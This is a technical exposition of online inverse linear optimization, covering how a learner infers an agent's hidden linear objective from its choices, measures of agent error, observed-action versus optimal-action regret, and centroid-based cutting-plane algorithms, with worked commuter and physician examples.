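# Inferring an agent's hidden objective from choices that include mistakes

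## The setting: a hidden objective behind observed choices

Ordinary optimization starts with an objective and constraints and computes the best decision. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, describe inverse optimization as the reverse, taking decisions as input and determining an objective, or constraints, under which those decisions are optimal or nearly so.

In online inverse linear optimization, an agent repeatedly chooses an item from a changing menu, and its objective is a weighted sum of the item's attributes. A learner recommends an item from each menu before seeing the agent's choice. The learner never sees the weights, but it tries to make recommendations that are nearly as good by those weights as the agent's own choices.

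*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) gives the example of a medical resident who watches an attending physician. Each patient has a few possible treatments, and the attending chooses one by weighing effectiveness against side effects and speed of recovery against cost, mostly without explaining the reasoning. The resident sees the choice and has to work out what to propose for the next patient.

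A real physician is sometimes tired or misinformed, and someone may have tampered with the records. The theory still starts with an agent who never errs, because the argument for that case shows which step an error can invalidate.

### Origins

Geophysicists were the first to work on inverse problems. *Inverse Optimization* (Ahuja and Orlin, 2001) describes how a geologist might model an earthquake zone by dividing it into square cells and recording when seismic waves reach the observation stations. The time a wave takes to travel between neighbouring cells is treated as the unknown length of an arc in a network. If waves travel along shortest paths, the arrival times constrain the arc lengths. *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem* (Burton and Toint, 1992) brought this problem into mathematical programming. The task there is to recover the arc costs of a graph from information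 about its shortest paths.

Ahuja and Orlin generalized it. Given a rough cost vector and one solution, their problem is to find the smallest change to the costs that makes the solution optimal. They proved that if the original problem is a linear program, so is the inverse problem, whether one measures the change by its weighted sum or by its largest weighted entry. In one of their applications, a planner knows which traffic flow would minimize total travel cost and looks for the cheapest set of road tolls that makes drivers choose it.

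In these formulations, the inferred objective must explain a single solution and stay close to a reference vector. Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider dropped both requirements in a 2017 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), in which a learner instead observes a stream of decisions. The full version, *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* (Bärmann, Martin and colleagues, 2018), notes that earlier methods mostly relied on duality and therefore needed convex problems. Its method needs only a routine that maximizes a linear function over the available actions, so it also handles yes-or-no decisions.

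Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, arrived at the same problem through navigation software. A map service must suggest one of many routes without knowing how the user weighs travel time against traffic or the number of turns, and it then sees which route the user took. They named the problem contextual recommendation, and researchers now use both names.

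### One round

Each action is a vector x of d numbers, one per attribute, where d is the dimension of the problem. The agent's hidden objective is a vector w* that gives each attribute a weight. The worth of x to the agent is the inner product ⟨w*, x⟩, which is each attribute multiplied by its weight, then summed.

Suppose a commuter cares about two things, minutes saved and euros saved compared with a bad default route, so d = 2. A euro is worth two minutes to this commuter, so w* = (1, 2). The learner does not know this and guesses that a euro is worth one minute, which is the vector (1, 1).

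| Route | Minutes saved | Euros saved | Worth under w* = (1, 2) | Worth under the guess (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ring road | 6 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Back road | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Round t of the protocol then runs as follows.

1. An action set X_t appears. Here it holds the three routes.
2. The learner recommends an action x̂_t from X_t. With the guess (1, 1) it recommends the motorway.
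3. The agent takes an action x_t. An agent who never errs takes one that maximizes ⟨w*, x⟩ over X_t, so the commuter takes the ring road.
4. The learner sees x_t and can revise its guess before the next round.

The learner never finds out what the ring road was worth or by how much the motorway fell short. This separates the problem from the contextual linear bandit, a standard model of recommendation in which the learner sees a (possibly noisy) reward for the action it recommended but never learns which action was best. Gollapudi and colleagues explain that the usual bandit algorithms need to estimate ⟨w*, x⟩ from those rewards, which are unavailable here. However, Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) note in their NeurIPS paper *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* that knowing the best action permits much smaller losses over a long run than knowing a noisy value does.

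The menus need not follow a probability distribution. The guarantees must hold even if an opponent who has watched every earlier round designs each menu to make the learner perform badly. The learner also cannot ask questions. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) contrasts this with marketing questionnaires, whose designers choose which products to show so that the answers will be informative. An action set must be nonempty and compact (bounded, with its boundary included) so that a best action exists, but it can be finite or infinite and need not be convex.

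### What one choice reveals

The commuter chose the ring road over the motorway, which is 4 minutes faster but costs 3 euros more, so a euro must be worth at least 4/3 of a minute to the commuter. The commuter also rejected the back road, which is 2 euros cheaper than the ring road but 6 minutes slower, so a euro is worth at most 3 minutes. This one choice limits the exchange rate to between 4/3 and 3 minutes per euro.

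In general, the choice of x_t places w* in the set of all vectors w with

⟨w, x_t⟩ ≥ ⟨w, x⟩ for every x in X_t.

This set is a cone, meaning that if it contains w, it contains every positive multiple of w. Each new choice gives another cone, and w* lies in all of them. Suppose the next day's menu has only two routes, a motorway that saves 11 minutes and a back road that saves 5 euros. The commuter takes the motorway, whose saving is worth 11 to them, against 10 for the back road. This choice implies that a euro is worth at most 2.2 minutes, which narrows the range to between 4/3 and 2.2.

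Besbes and colleagues take the narrowest circular cone that contains every objective consistent with the choices so far, and use the angle between its axis and its edge to measure the remaining uncertainty. If the learner has to make one more decision on an arbitrary menu, its best policy is to act as if the axis were the true objective. Its worst possible loss is then the sine of that angle, for a w* of length 1 and a menu of diameter at most 1. For the commuter, the angle is about 9.2 degrees after the first day and 6.2 after the second, so the worst loss is roughly 0.16 and then 0.11.

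The full cone can be expensive to use. It has one inequality for every action on the menu, and a city has an enormous number of routes. Many algorithms therefore keep a single comparison, the one between the agent's choice and the learner's own recommendation. Let ŵ_t be the learner's estimate of w*, let x̂_t be the best action under that estimate, and write δ_t = x_t − x̂_t for the difference. Two facts follow immediately:

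- ⟨w*, δ_t⟩ ≥ 0, because the agent's action is best under w*;
- ⟨ŵ_t, δ_t⟩ ≤ 0, because the recommendation is best under ŵ_t.

Subtract the second from the first, and call the result r_t:

r_t = ⟨w* − ŵ_t, δ_t⟩ ≥ 0.

The flat boundary through ŵ_t at right angles to δ_t (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) cuts the space of objectives into two halves, and w* lies in the half towards which δ_t points, or on the boundary itself. That half is the halfspace the learner infers from the round. On the commuter's first day, δ_t = (6, 3) − (10, 0) = (−4, 3), so the learner should put less weight on minutes and more on euros. If the choice and the recommendation are the same, δ_t is zero and the comparison yields no halfspace, but the learner has lost nothing in that round.

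The recommendation fell short of the choice by ⟨w*, δ_t⟩. This shortfall is also at most r_t, because ⟨ŵ_t, δ_t⟩ is zero or negative. On the first day the shortfall is 12 − 10 = 2 and r_t is 3. An algorithm that keeps the sum of the r_t small therefore keeps the sum of the shortfalls small.

Gollapudi and colleagues turned this observation into a purely geometric game. The learner names a point, and an opponent answers with a halfspace that contains w* and has the named point on its boundary. The opponent must be allowed to see the point before answering, because whoever designs the menu may already know the learner's estimate.

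Cai, Gupta and colleagues observe in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (preprint, September 2026) that the derivation requires only that the agent's action be at least as good as the recommendation under w*, not that it be the best on the menu. A choice misleads the learner about the halfspace only if it is bad enough to make r_t negative.

### Why only the direction matters

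Multiplying w* by ten makes every route worth ten times as much but doesn't change the commuter's ranking of routes, so every choice stays the same. A learner therefore can't distinguish w* from 10w* using any sequence of choices. The learner can hope to find only the direction of w*, which in two dimensions is the exchange rate between minutes and euros.

The length of w* still sets the unit in which losses are measured, so researchers fix or bound it by convention. Gupta and colleagues require w* and all actions to have length at most 1. Besbes and colleagues set the length of w* to exactly 1 and note that their bounds can be read as losses per unit of its true length. Bärmann and colleagues require only that w* lie in a bounded set that the learner knows in advance.

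How quickly the learner can find the direction of w* depends on the shape of the menu. Suppose minutes and euros are suitably rescaled and the commuter can choose any combination inside a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The best point under w* is then w* divided by its own length, about (0.45, 0.89). This point gives the direction of w*, so the learner can read off two minutes per euro after a single round. Oki and Sakaue, in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (ICML 2026), make this point about curved action sets in general, where the cone of objectives that explains the choice collapses to a single ray.

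At the corner of a polygon, a range of directions of w* produces the same choice. The corner stays optimal as w* rotates, until w* is perpendicular to one of the two edges that meet there. Routes, schedules and selections of products give action sets with corners, which are polyhedra in higher dimensions. These sets make the problem difficult. An opponent who designs the action sets will never offer a disc, because the learner would incur a loss at most once and then know everything it needs.

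### How to score the learner

Distance from w* is a poor way to judge the learner's estimate. Scale is one problem, and Oki and Sakaue raise a deeper one, which is that some components of w* may never affect which action is best, and then no learner can infer them. If every route in the commuter's town is toll-free, the choices carry no information about the value of a euro. The learner's ignorance of that value does the commuter no harm, at least until the town introduces a toll.

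Another option is to compare actions. Dong, Chen and Zeng (2018), in *Generalized Inverse Optimization through Online Learning*, score an estimate by the squared distance between the observed decision and the nearest decision that is optimal under the estimate. This distance has a direct physical meaning and suits their setting, where measurement noise may corrupt the decisions. Their analysis assumes objectives with a single best decision, but linear objectives often have several. Under w* = (1, 2), the original motorway and the back road are both worth 10. If they are the only options, a learner that guesses (1, 1) recommends the motorway. If the commuter happens to take the back road, the squared distance is 10² + 5² = 125, even though the commuter would have lost nothing by taking the motorway.

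The measure that the online literature adopted is regret, the value that the agent would have lost by following every recommendation:

R_T = ⟨w*, x_1 − x̂_1⟩ + … + ⟨w*, x_T − x̂_T⟩,

where T, the horizon, is the number of rounds. If the agent never errs, no term is negative, because nothing on the menu beats x_t under w*. In the example, suppose that the learner revises its guess to (1, 2.5) after the first day, which fits everything it has seen. On the second day it recommends the back road, worth 12.5 by its own estimate against 11 for the motorway, and loses 1. With the 2 from the first day, the regret is 3. The learner itself cannot compute this figure, or any term in it, since every term involves w*. Proofs have to bound a sum that the algorithm never observes.

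An estimate can be wrong without adding to the learner's regret. The guess (1, 2.5) ranks the first day's three routes well enough to pick the ring road, so the learner would have no regret from keeping it if the same menu appeared every morning. Regret arises only when a menu contains two actions that the estimate and w* rank differently, and it is proportional to how much the difference matters to the agent.

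### Proper and improper learners

The learner in the commuter example fixes a nonzero estimate ŵ_t before it sees the menu, then recommends the best action on the menu under that estimate. The estimate has to be nonzero because the zero vector makes all actions equally good. Cai and colleagues call such a learner proper. An improper learner can use any rule to choose a recommendation from the menu and the history, and it need not estimate an objective.

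The extra freedom can be useful. Suppose the learner cannot tell whether a euro is worth one minute or three, and the menu offers the original motorway, the back road, and a bridge route that saves 5 minutes and 2.40 euros. If a euro is worth one minute, the motorway is best and the bridge falls short by 2.6 minutes. If a euro is worth three minutes, the back road is best and the bridge falls short by 2.8 minutes. Either of the other two routes risks a loss of 5 minutes, so the bridge is the cautious recommendation. But no commuter who likes saving both time and money would rank the bridge first at any exchange rate, so a proper learner whose estimate gives both savings a positive weight will never recommend it.

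Proper learners have their own advantages. They find the recommendation with one linear optimization over the menu, and fast routines exist for this even when the menu holds every path through a road network. The resident with an explicit estimate can also say what the attending physician seems to care about, which a resident with only a rule for picking treatments cannot do. The halfspace argument also requires a proper learner. Its second inequality, ⟨ŵ_t, δ_t⟩ ≤ 0, holds because the recommendation is the best action under ŵ_t. An improper learner may have no such ŵ_t, and then r_t has no meaning.

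## Measuring the agent's errors and the learner's loss

What the resident can learn from a physician who makes mistakes depends on how bad the mistakes are, so guarantees bound the learner's loss in terms of the agent's errors. Researchers measure the errors in three ways and the loss in two, and a bound that holds for one combination of measures may be impossible for another.

### Three measures of error

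Let x*_t be a best action in X_t under w*. The gap of round t is ⟨w*, x*_t − x_t⟩, the value the agent loses by taking x_t instead of x*_t. It is zero if x_t is also a best action and positive otherwise.

- The corruption count C is the number of rounds with a positive gap.
- The total suboptimality D_T is the sum of the gaps over T rounds.
- The violation total N_T is the sum of max(0, −r_t), where r_t = ⟨w* − ŵ_t, x_t − x̂_t⟩ as before.

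Oki and Sakaue use the count, which they take from contextual search. In that related problem, the learner sees a vector and must estimate its inner product with w*, which could represent a buyer's valuation of a product. A count suits tampering, because an intruder may be able to alter only a few records but can write anything into them. Sakaue and colleagues use the total suboptimality, which suits a physician whose errors are frequent but usually small.

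The violation total N_T comes from the proofs for the error-free case, which need r_t ≥ 0 in every round. It adds up the amounts by which this inequality fails. Cai and colleagues give an adversary a budget C for such failures, and Gupta and colleagues use C in the same sense. C has a different meaning in Oki and Sakaue's bounds.

C does not measure how bad each mistake is, and D_T does not measure how many there were. Anyone who knew w* could compute both from the menus and the choices. N_T also depends on the learner's estimates, so two learners who watch the same physician can have different violation totals.

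### Four rounds with a fallible agent

Suppose the attending physician gives effectiveness a weight of 0.8 and speed of recovery a weight of 0.6, so w* = (0.8, 0.6). Treatment e1 = (1, 0) is effective but slow, and is worth 0.8. Treatment e2 = (0, 1) is fast but less effective, and is worth 0.6. The last round adds a compromise, m = (0.5, 0.5), which is worth 0.7. We take the resident's estimates as given, whichever algorithm produced them.

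| Round | Estimate ŵ_t | Menu | Recommendation | Agent's action | Gap | r_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | e1, e2 | e2 | e1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | e1, e2 | e1 | e2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (0.71, 0.70) | e1, e2 | e1 | e2 | 0.2 | −0.19 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | e1, m, e2 | e2 | m | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The physician chooses badly in three of the four rounds, so C = 3. The gaps add up to D_T = 0.5. Only one r_t is negative, so N_T = 0.19.

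Rounds 2 and 3 have the same menu, the same recommendation and the same mistake, but they affect the learner differently. To see why, write −r_t as

−r_t = ⟨w*, x̂_t − x_t⟩ − ⟨ŵ_t, x̂_t − x_t⟩.

This is the true advantage of the recommendation over the agent's action, minus the advantage the learner believes it has. The true advantage of e1 over e2 is 0.2. In round 2 the resident believes it is 1. The physician's choice of e2 is a mistake, but it happens to push the resident's estimate in the right direction, which is down. In round 3 the resident believes the advantage is only 0.01, so the same choice lowers an estimate that is already too low. A mistake violates the inequality only if the learner underestimates how much better its recommendation was.

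In round 4 the physician misses the best treatment but still does better than the resident, so the comparison between m and e2 is correct and the learner can use it like any other.

Cai and colleagues describe a corrupted round as one where the agent's action is worth less than the recommendation. Rounds 2 and 3 both fit this description, but under the inequality in the paper's formal definition, only round 3 uses any of the adversary's budget.

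The resident cannot compute C, D_T or N_T, because all three depend on w*. But for any candidate objective w, the resident can compute the suboptimality loss used by Sakaue and colleagues, which is the value the physician would have given up in a round if w were the true objective. D_T is the sum of this loss over the rounds at w = w*. Over the four rounds, the sum is 0.5 at w*, 0.3 at (0.6, 0.8), and zero at any vector with two equal weights, since all three treatments then tie. The candidate with the smallest sum therefore need not be the true objective, even though it makes the physician look most competent.

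### How the measures are ordered

A fourth quantity helps to connect the other three. The agent's deficit in round t is the amount by which its action falls below the recommendation under w*, or zero if it does not fall below:

max(0, ⟨w*, x̂_t − x_t⟩).

Let S_T be the sum of the deficits. For every proper learner,

N_T ≤ S_T ≤ D_T ≤ C × (largest gap in any round).

Each inequality has a short proof.

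1. The recommendation is best under ŵ_t, so the learner's believed advantage ⟨ŵ_t, x̂_t − x_t⟩ is at least zero. Subtracting it from the true advantage can only make the result smaller, so −r_t ≤ ⟨w*, x̂_t − x_t⟩. Replacing negative values by zero on both sides and summing gives N_T ≤ S_T.
2. The recommendation is itself on the menu, so it is worth at most as much as x*_t. The agent's deficit against the recommendation is therefore at most its gap against x*_t, and summing gives S_T ≤ D_T.
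3. Only C of the gaps are positive, and none exceeds the largest, which gives the last inequality.

In the example, the deficits are 0.2 in rounds 2 and 3 and zero in the other rounds, so the chain is 0.19 ≤ 0.4 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.6.

*Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, preprint, November 2026) proves a bound in terms of N_T and then uses N_T ≤ D_T to replace N_T with D_T. A bound in terms of N_T always implies one in terms of D_T, which implies one in terms of C if the gaps are bounded. The reverse implications can fail badly because each inequality can be very loose.

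N_T can be far below S_T when the estimate is badly wrong. If round 2 were repeated a hundred times with the estimate stuck at (1, 0), the deficits would add up to 20, but N_T would still be zero. If the learner updated its estimate, each choice of e2 would reduce e1's estimated advantage, and once that fell below 0.2, further mistakes of the same kind would count as violations.

S_T can be far below D_T when the learner has adopted the agent's mistake. Suppose the physician keeps choosing e2 and the resident comes to rank e2 first too. From then on the recommendation and the choice agree, so there are no deficits or violations. The physician still gives up 0.2 with every patient, so after a hundred patients D_T has grown by 20, while S_T and N_T have not changed.

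The last inequality is loose when the sizes of the mistakes vary. Suppose a physician makes 1,000 mistakes with a gap of 0.001 each and one mistake with a gap of 1. Then D_T is 2, but C times the largest gap is 1,001. If one physician made the 1,000 small mistakes and another made the large one, both would have D_T = 1, but C would be 1,000 for the first and 1 for the second.

In general, no fixed multiple of the total suboptimality D_T bounds the mistake count C, because the gap between the best action and a suboptimal one can be arbitrarily small. Such a bound requires every suboptimal action to be worse than the best one by at least some fixed γ > 0. Each mistake then adds at least γ to D_T, so C is at most D_T/γ. Oki and Sakaue's guarantee uses the mistake count, and they list an extension to total suboptimality as future work.

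### The units of N_T

Unlike C and D_T, N_T depends on the scale of ŵ_t. Multiplying ŵ_t by a positive number changes r_t but not the recommendation or the gaps. In round 3, an estimate twenty times as long, (14.2, 14), would raise the believed advantage from 0.01 to 0.2 and remove the violation.

A learner gains nothing by inflating its estimates in this way, because the proofs bound its loss by the sum of the r_t, and longer estimates make the positive terms larger. With an estimate twenty times as long, r_1 would be 4.2 instead of 0.4.

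Papers also differ in whether they divide δ_t = x_t − x̂_t by its length. Sakaue's analysis leaves δ_t unscaled, and N_T here follows that convention. Cai and colleagues divide δ_t by its length before computing the violation, as do Gupta and colleagues. In round 3, where δ_t has length √2, this changes the violation from 0.19 to about 0.13.

The difference matters more when the two actions are close together. Suppose both treatments in round 3 had only a hundredth of their effect. The gap would shrink from 0.2 to 0.002 and the violation to 0.0019, but the violation divided by length would still be 0.13. A small D_T therefore does not guarantee a small total in the normalized version. If the recommendation and the choice differ by at least some fixed length whenever they differ, the two versions agree up to a constant factor.

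Cai and colleagues also bound their normalized total in terms of the number of bad rounds. If w* has length at most 1, their algorithm keeps the estimate close enough to w* that no round can violate the inequality by more than √3, so C₀ bad rounds add at most √3 × C₀ to the total.

### Two regrets

When the agent never errs, its action is also the best one, so comparing the recommendations with either gives the same regret. With errors there are two regrets. The observed-action regret R_obs is the same sum as R_T, with terms ⟨w*, x_t − x̂_t⟩, and compares the recommendations with what the agent did. The optimal-action regret compares them with the best available actions:

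R* = Σ ⟨w*, x*_t − x̂_t⟩.

Splitting x*_t − x̂_t into (x*_t − x_t) + (x_t − x̂_t) and summing over the rounds gives

R* = D_T + R_obs.

The learner's loss relative to the best actions is therefore the agent's loss relative to those actions plus the learner's loss relative to the agent.

| Round | Agent minus recommendation (R_obs) | Best minus agent (D_T) | Best minus recommendation (R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
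| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

R_obs is negative because the physician did worse than the resident in rounds 2 and 3, and those mistakes outweigh the resident's losses in rounds 1 and 4. The resident recommended the worst treatment on the menu in both of those losing rounds, so a negative R_obs does not mean the recommendations were good. R* has no negative terms, so one round cannot offset the loss from another.

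A learner that knew w* would have R* = 0 and R_obs = −D_T, the lowest value R_obs can take. A learner that correctly predicted each of the agent's choices and recommended it would have R_obs = 0 and R* = D_T.

On a fixed sequence of menus and choices, D_T is the same for every learner, so R* and R_obs differ by a constant and rank learners identically. Choosing between them affects what counts as zero loss, and therefore what kind of bound a learner can achieve.

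R_obs is easier to bound than R*. The inequality ⟨w*, δ_t⟩ ≤ r_t holds even when the agent makes mistakes, so R_obs is at most the sum of the r_t. To bound R*, one can bound this sum and then add D_T.

Cai and colleagues use another total in their underlying geometric game, the sum of only the positive r_t. This is at least as large as the sum of all the r_t, so an upper bound on it is also an upper bound on R_obs, up to the factor for the length of δ_t. In the four rounds, the positive r_t add up to 1.4 without that normalization, although R_obs is −0.1.

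### When the agent flips coins

To see how far apart the two regrets can be, suppose the first m menus each contain only two actions, e and −e, where e is a unit vector. The hidden objective makes e worth either a or −a, each with probability one half, for some a > 0. The agent has stopped paying attention and chooses by flipping a fair coin in each of these rounds.

The coins carry no information about which action is better. Whatever method the learner uses, proper or improper, its recommendation in each round is right with probability one half. On average:

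- the best action is worth a per round;
- the recommendation is worth 0;
- the agent's action is also worth 0.

Over the m rounds, R* therefore has an expected value of am, and R_obs has an expected value of 0. The agent loses 2a in about half of the rounds, so the expected total suboptimality is also am, and the identity R* = D_T + R_obs holds in expectation. Later rounds cannot reduce R* because it has no negative terms.

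The agent errs in about m/2 rounds and never in more than m. Since the expected R* averages am over the two possible signs, it is at least am for at least one of them. So for every learner there is a hidden objective for which an agent who makes at most m mistakes causes an expected loss of at least am. This means that no learner's R* can grow more slowly than linearly in the number of corrupted rounds.

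The argument requires the coin flips to come before the learner knows the sign. If the agent had already chosen reliably from this menu many times, a cautious learner could ignore the coin flips. Its R* would not grow, and its R_obs would fall by a per round on average. The loss also ends if the errors stop, because once the same menu has appeared 2m + 1 times with at most m mistakes, the majority choice is the better action. Only errors that continue at a constant rate can make the loss grow in proportion to T.

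### Square-root bounds and what they leave out

No such lower bound stands in the way for R_obs. Sakaue and colleagues, in their peer-reviewed NeurIPS paper of 2025, bound it by

O(d ln T + √(D_T · d ln T))

when the menus and the set of possible objectives have bounded size. The notation O(·) means at most a constant multiple of the expression inside. Sakaue removes the dependence on T and, for objectives of length at most 1, obtains O(√d + d^(1/4) √D_T).

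Adding D_T converts either result into a bound on R*, but most of the benefit of the square root is then lost. For example, if d = 100 and D_T = 1,000, Sakaue's bound on R_obs is 10 + 100 = 110, ignoring constant factors. The corresponding bound on R* is 1,110, and nine tenths of it is the agent's own loss. If D_T is 10 instead, the two bounds are 20 and 30, so the choice of regret hardly matters. The bounds differ greatly once D_T is much larger than √d.

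Sakaue simplifies the converted bound to O(√d + D_T), using the fact that the geometric mean of two numbers is at most their average. That form is shorter but hides the constant in front of D_T. The identity itself gives

R* ≤ D_T + O(√d + d^(1/4) √D_T),

where D_T has a coefficient of exactly 1. The coin-flip example shows that no learner can improve on this coefficient, because the expected R* there equals the expected D_T however large m is.

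The hidden constant on D_T matters when converting a bound on R* into a bound on R_obs. If a learner guarantees R* ≤ A + 3D_T, subtracting D_T gives R_obs ≤ A + 2D_T, which is still linear in the agent's errors. A bound on R* with a loose constant therefore gives little information about how well the learner does compared with the agent.

### Are the two regrets interchangeable?

Oki and Sakaue measure their learner by R_obs and remark that the two definitions admit "essentially the same bounds" up to constant factors. They reason that the gap is positive in at most C rounds, so R* exceeds R_obs by at most a constant times C. They also state that R_obs is Ω(C) in the worst case, meaning at least a constant multiple of C.

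The argument for the upper bound on R* is sound. It combines the identity with D_T ≤ C × (largest gap) and the assumption that the largest gap is bounded by a constant. If a bound on R_obs is already linear in C, adding another multiple of C keeps it linear. This covers the paper's guarantee, O((C + 1) d log d).

The claim that R_obs is Ω(C) is stated without proof, and it cannot hold for every learner. When the gaps are bounded, D_T is at most a constant times C. Sakaue's bound is then O(√d + d^(1/4) √C), which for a fixed d grows only with the square root of C. The earlier bound of Sakaue and colleagues also contradicts the claim when C is much larger than d ln T. Both bounds apply to any compact menu, including the combinatorial ones that Oki and Sakaue study. The coin-flip example doesn't support the claim either, since it makes R* linear in C but leaves the expected R_obs at zero.

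The claim does hold for some learners, including Oki and Sakaue's own. Their algorithm uses the agent's choices to record which attributes rank above which others, and erases the record when the rankings contradict each other. Suppose there are two goods, A and B, and a unit of B is worth g more to the agent than a unit of A. In odd rounds the agent divides five units between the goods, and in even rounds it picks a single unit.

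1. In round 1 the record is empty, so the learner has to break a tie. Suppose its rule favours A. It recommends five units of A, the agent correctly takes five of B, and the learner loses 5g. The record now ranks B above A.
2. In round 2 the learner recommends B. The agent mistakenly takes A, which makes the learner's result better than the agent's by g. The rankings now contradict each other, so the learner erases the record.

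This pattern repeats every two rounds. For each mistake the agent makes, R_obs increases by a net 4g and R* by a net 5g, so both regrets grow linearly in C. Breaking the tie at random would halve the loss in the odd rounds, but R_obs would still increase by 1.5g per mistake on average.

Cai and colleagues likewise cite a "trivial" Ω(C) lower bound, where C is the violation total, and it is correct for their tally. In the coin-flip example, the learner recommends the worse action half of the time, and the coin picks the other action in half of those cases. In those rounds r_t is at least 2a, so the positive r_t add up to at least am/2 on average, while the violation total cannot exceed 2am. The lower bound does not apply to R_obs, because R_obs also counts the rounds in which the agent did worse than the learner.

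The remark therefore holds for guarantees that are at least linear in C, but not for the square-root guarantees, where replacing R_obs by R* changes a bound that grows like √C into one that must grow like C.

### Imitating the agent or serving its objective

R_obs suits a learner that must perform as well as the agent. If the hospital wants residents who treat patients as well as the attending physician does, the physician's results are the natural standard, mistakes included. Sakaue and colleagues choose R_obs for a related reason. If the agent's observed action is the zero vector in every round, the learner learns nothing about w*, and its loss against the best actions can grow in proportion to T. A small R_obs does guarantee that recommendations are nearly optimal on average when the agent's choices are.

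R_obs measures imitation by the value of the learner's choices, so the learner does not have to copy individual choices. In the four-round example, R_obs was below zero even though the recommendation differed from the physician's choice in every round.

R* suits a learner that is supposed to serve the agent's objective. A commuter who wants to save time and money but sometimes misjudges the traffic gains nothing from a map service that makes the same mistakes. Likewise, a patient cares about the quality of the treatment, not whether the attending physician would have made the same mistake. As Sakaue and colleagues note, research on contextual search also compares the learner with the optimal choice, even when the feedback is corrupted, and its bounds are linear in the amount of corruption.

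The source of the errors can also determine which measure is appropriate. If the physician chose badly, R_obs compares the resident's choice with a treatment the physician actually chose. If the physician chose well but someone later falsified the record, x_t is a treatment that nobody chose, and doing as well as x_t is no achievement. R* is then the meaningful measure, and its linear dependence on the errors is unavoidable.

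## Eliminating candidate objectives, and how one bad choice breaks it

A natural way to find w* is to start with every possible objective and discard those that the agent's choices rule out. Gollapudi and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm whose regret grows only logarithmically with the horizon T. The guarantee requires that the agent never make a mistake, and a single one can make the regret grow in proportion to T.

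### Cutting through the centre

The learner keeps a convex set K_t, called the knowledge set, of candidates for w*. It starts as the unit ball, or as a smaller convex set if the learner already knows something about w*, for instance that no weight is negative. The simplest form of a round runs as follows.

1. The learner computes the centroid of K_t, which is the average of all its points, and uses it as the estimate ŵ_t.
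2. It recommends the best action under ŵ_t.
3. If the agent takes a different action, the learner keeps only the candidates w with ⟨w − ŵ_t, δ_t⟩ ≥ 0, where δ_t is again the agent's action minus the recommendation. If the two actions agree, K_t stays the same.

This is a cutting-plane method, which researchers in convex optimization have used for decades to find a good point with few queries. A classical method may soon produce a plane that passes close to w*, but later planes may pass far from it, and the learner's regret here adds up over all rounds. The old guarantees are therefore not enough, so Gollapudi and colleagues bound the sum of the distances from w* to all the cutting planes. The distance in round t is r_t divided by the length of δ_t. That length is at most 2 when all actions lie in the unit ball, so the total regret is at most twice the sum of the distances.

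### Why each cut removes a constant fraction

The learner chooses a point that the plane passes through, but not the plane's direction. The centroid is a good choice because, by Grünbaum's theorem, any plane through the centroid of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side. After such a cut, K_t therefore keeps at most about 63% of its volume.

The proof compares the body with a cone. Call the side whose volume we want to bound from below the front.

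1. Replace every slice parallel to the cut by a round slice of the same volume. The volumes on both sides and the centroid's distance from the cut stay the same, and the body remains convex.
2. Reshape the front into a cone with the same volume, whose base is the slice on the cut. Then extend the cone backwards until the part behind the cut has its old volume too. Both changes move volume forwards, so the centroid of the full cone lies on the cut or in front of it.
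3. The centroid of a cone in d dimensions lies d/(d + 1) of the way from the tip to the base. The part between the tip and the centroid is a copy of the whole cone, shrunk by this factor in every direction, so it has (d/(d + 1))^d of the volume. The front contains this part.

The fraction is 4/9 in two dimensions and 27/64 in three, and it falls towards 1/e as d grows.

### From volume to regret

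A knowledge set with little volume can still lead to large losses. A long needle has almost no volume, but if the next comparison separates one end from the other, the estimate may be far from w* in the direction of δ_t. The width of K_t in that direction bounds the loss. This width is the distance between the two planes perpendicular to δ_t that just enclose the set. Since ŵ_t and w* both lie in K_t, the distance from w* to the cutting plane is at most this width.

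Gollapudi and colleagues connect volume and width by padding K_t with all points within 1/T of it. The padded set contains a ball of radius 1/T, however thin K_t becomes. They use the centroid of the padded set, which still lies in K_t, as the estimate. The proof then treats narrow and wide rounds separately.

- In a narrow round, the width is below 50d/T. Even if all T rounds are narrow, the distances add up to at most 50d.
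- In a wide round, the padding is thin compared with the set, and the cut removes at least a tenth of the padded volume. The fraction is smaller than Grünbaum's 37% because the learner pads the set again after cutting it, and the new padding spills over the cut.

The padded volume starts at no more than 2^d times the volume of the unit ball and never falls below T^(−d) times that volume. If there are n wide rounds, then 0.9^n × 2^d ≥ T^(−d), which gives

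n ≤ d ln(2T) / ln(10/9) ≈ 9.5 d ln(2T).

Each wide round contributes a distance of at most 2, so the regret is O(d log T). With 10 attributes and a million rounds, at most about 1,380 rounds are wide. Every tenfold increase in T adds about 22 wide rounds per attribute to the bound.

For a bound that does not depend on T, the same paper replaces the centroid with the centre of the John ellipsoid, an ellipsoid inside K_t that would cover all of K_t if scaled up by a factor of d. A cut through the centre removes half of the ellipsoid. K_t has at most d^d times the ellipsoid's volume, so the cut removes at least 1/(2d^d) of K_t. This fraction is tiny, but the same argument works for every thickness of padding, so the proof can use thick padding for wide rounds and thin padding for narrow ones. The losses at ever smaller widths then add up to a finite sum.

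The resulting bound is exp(O(d log d)), which is exponential because of the factor d^d. For d = 10, the expression in the proof, d^(2(d+1)), is 10^22, so O(d log T) is the better guarantee at any realistic horizon. The exponential bound also holds for the plain centroid of K_t, and the paper leaves open whether the true regret of either rule is polynomial in d.

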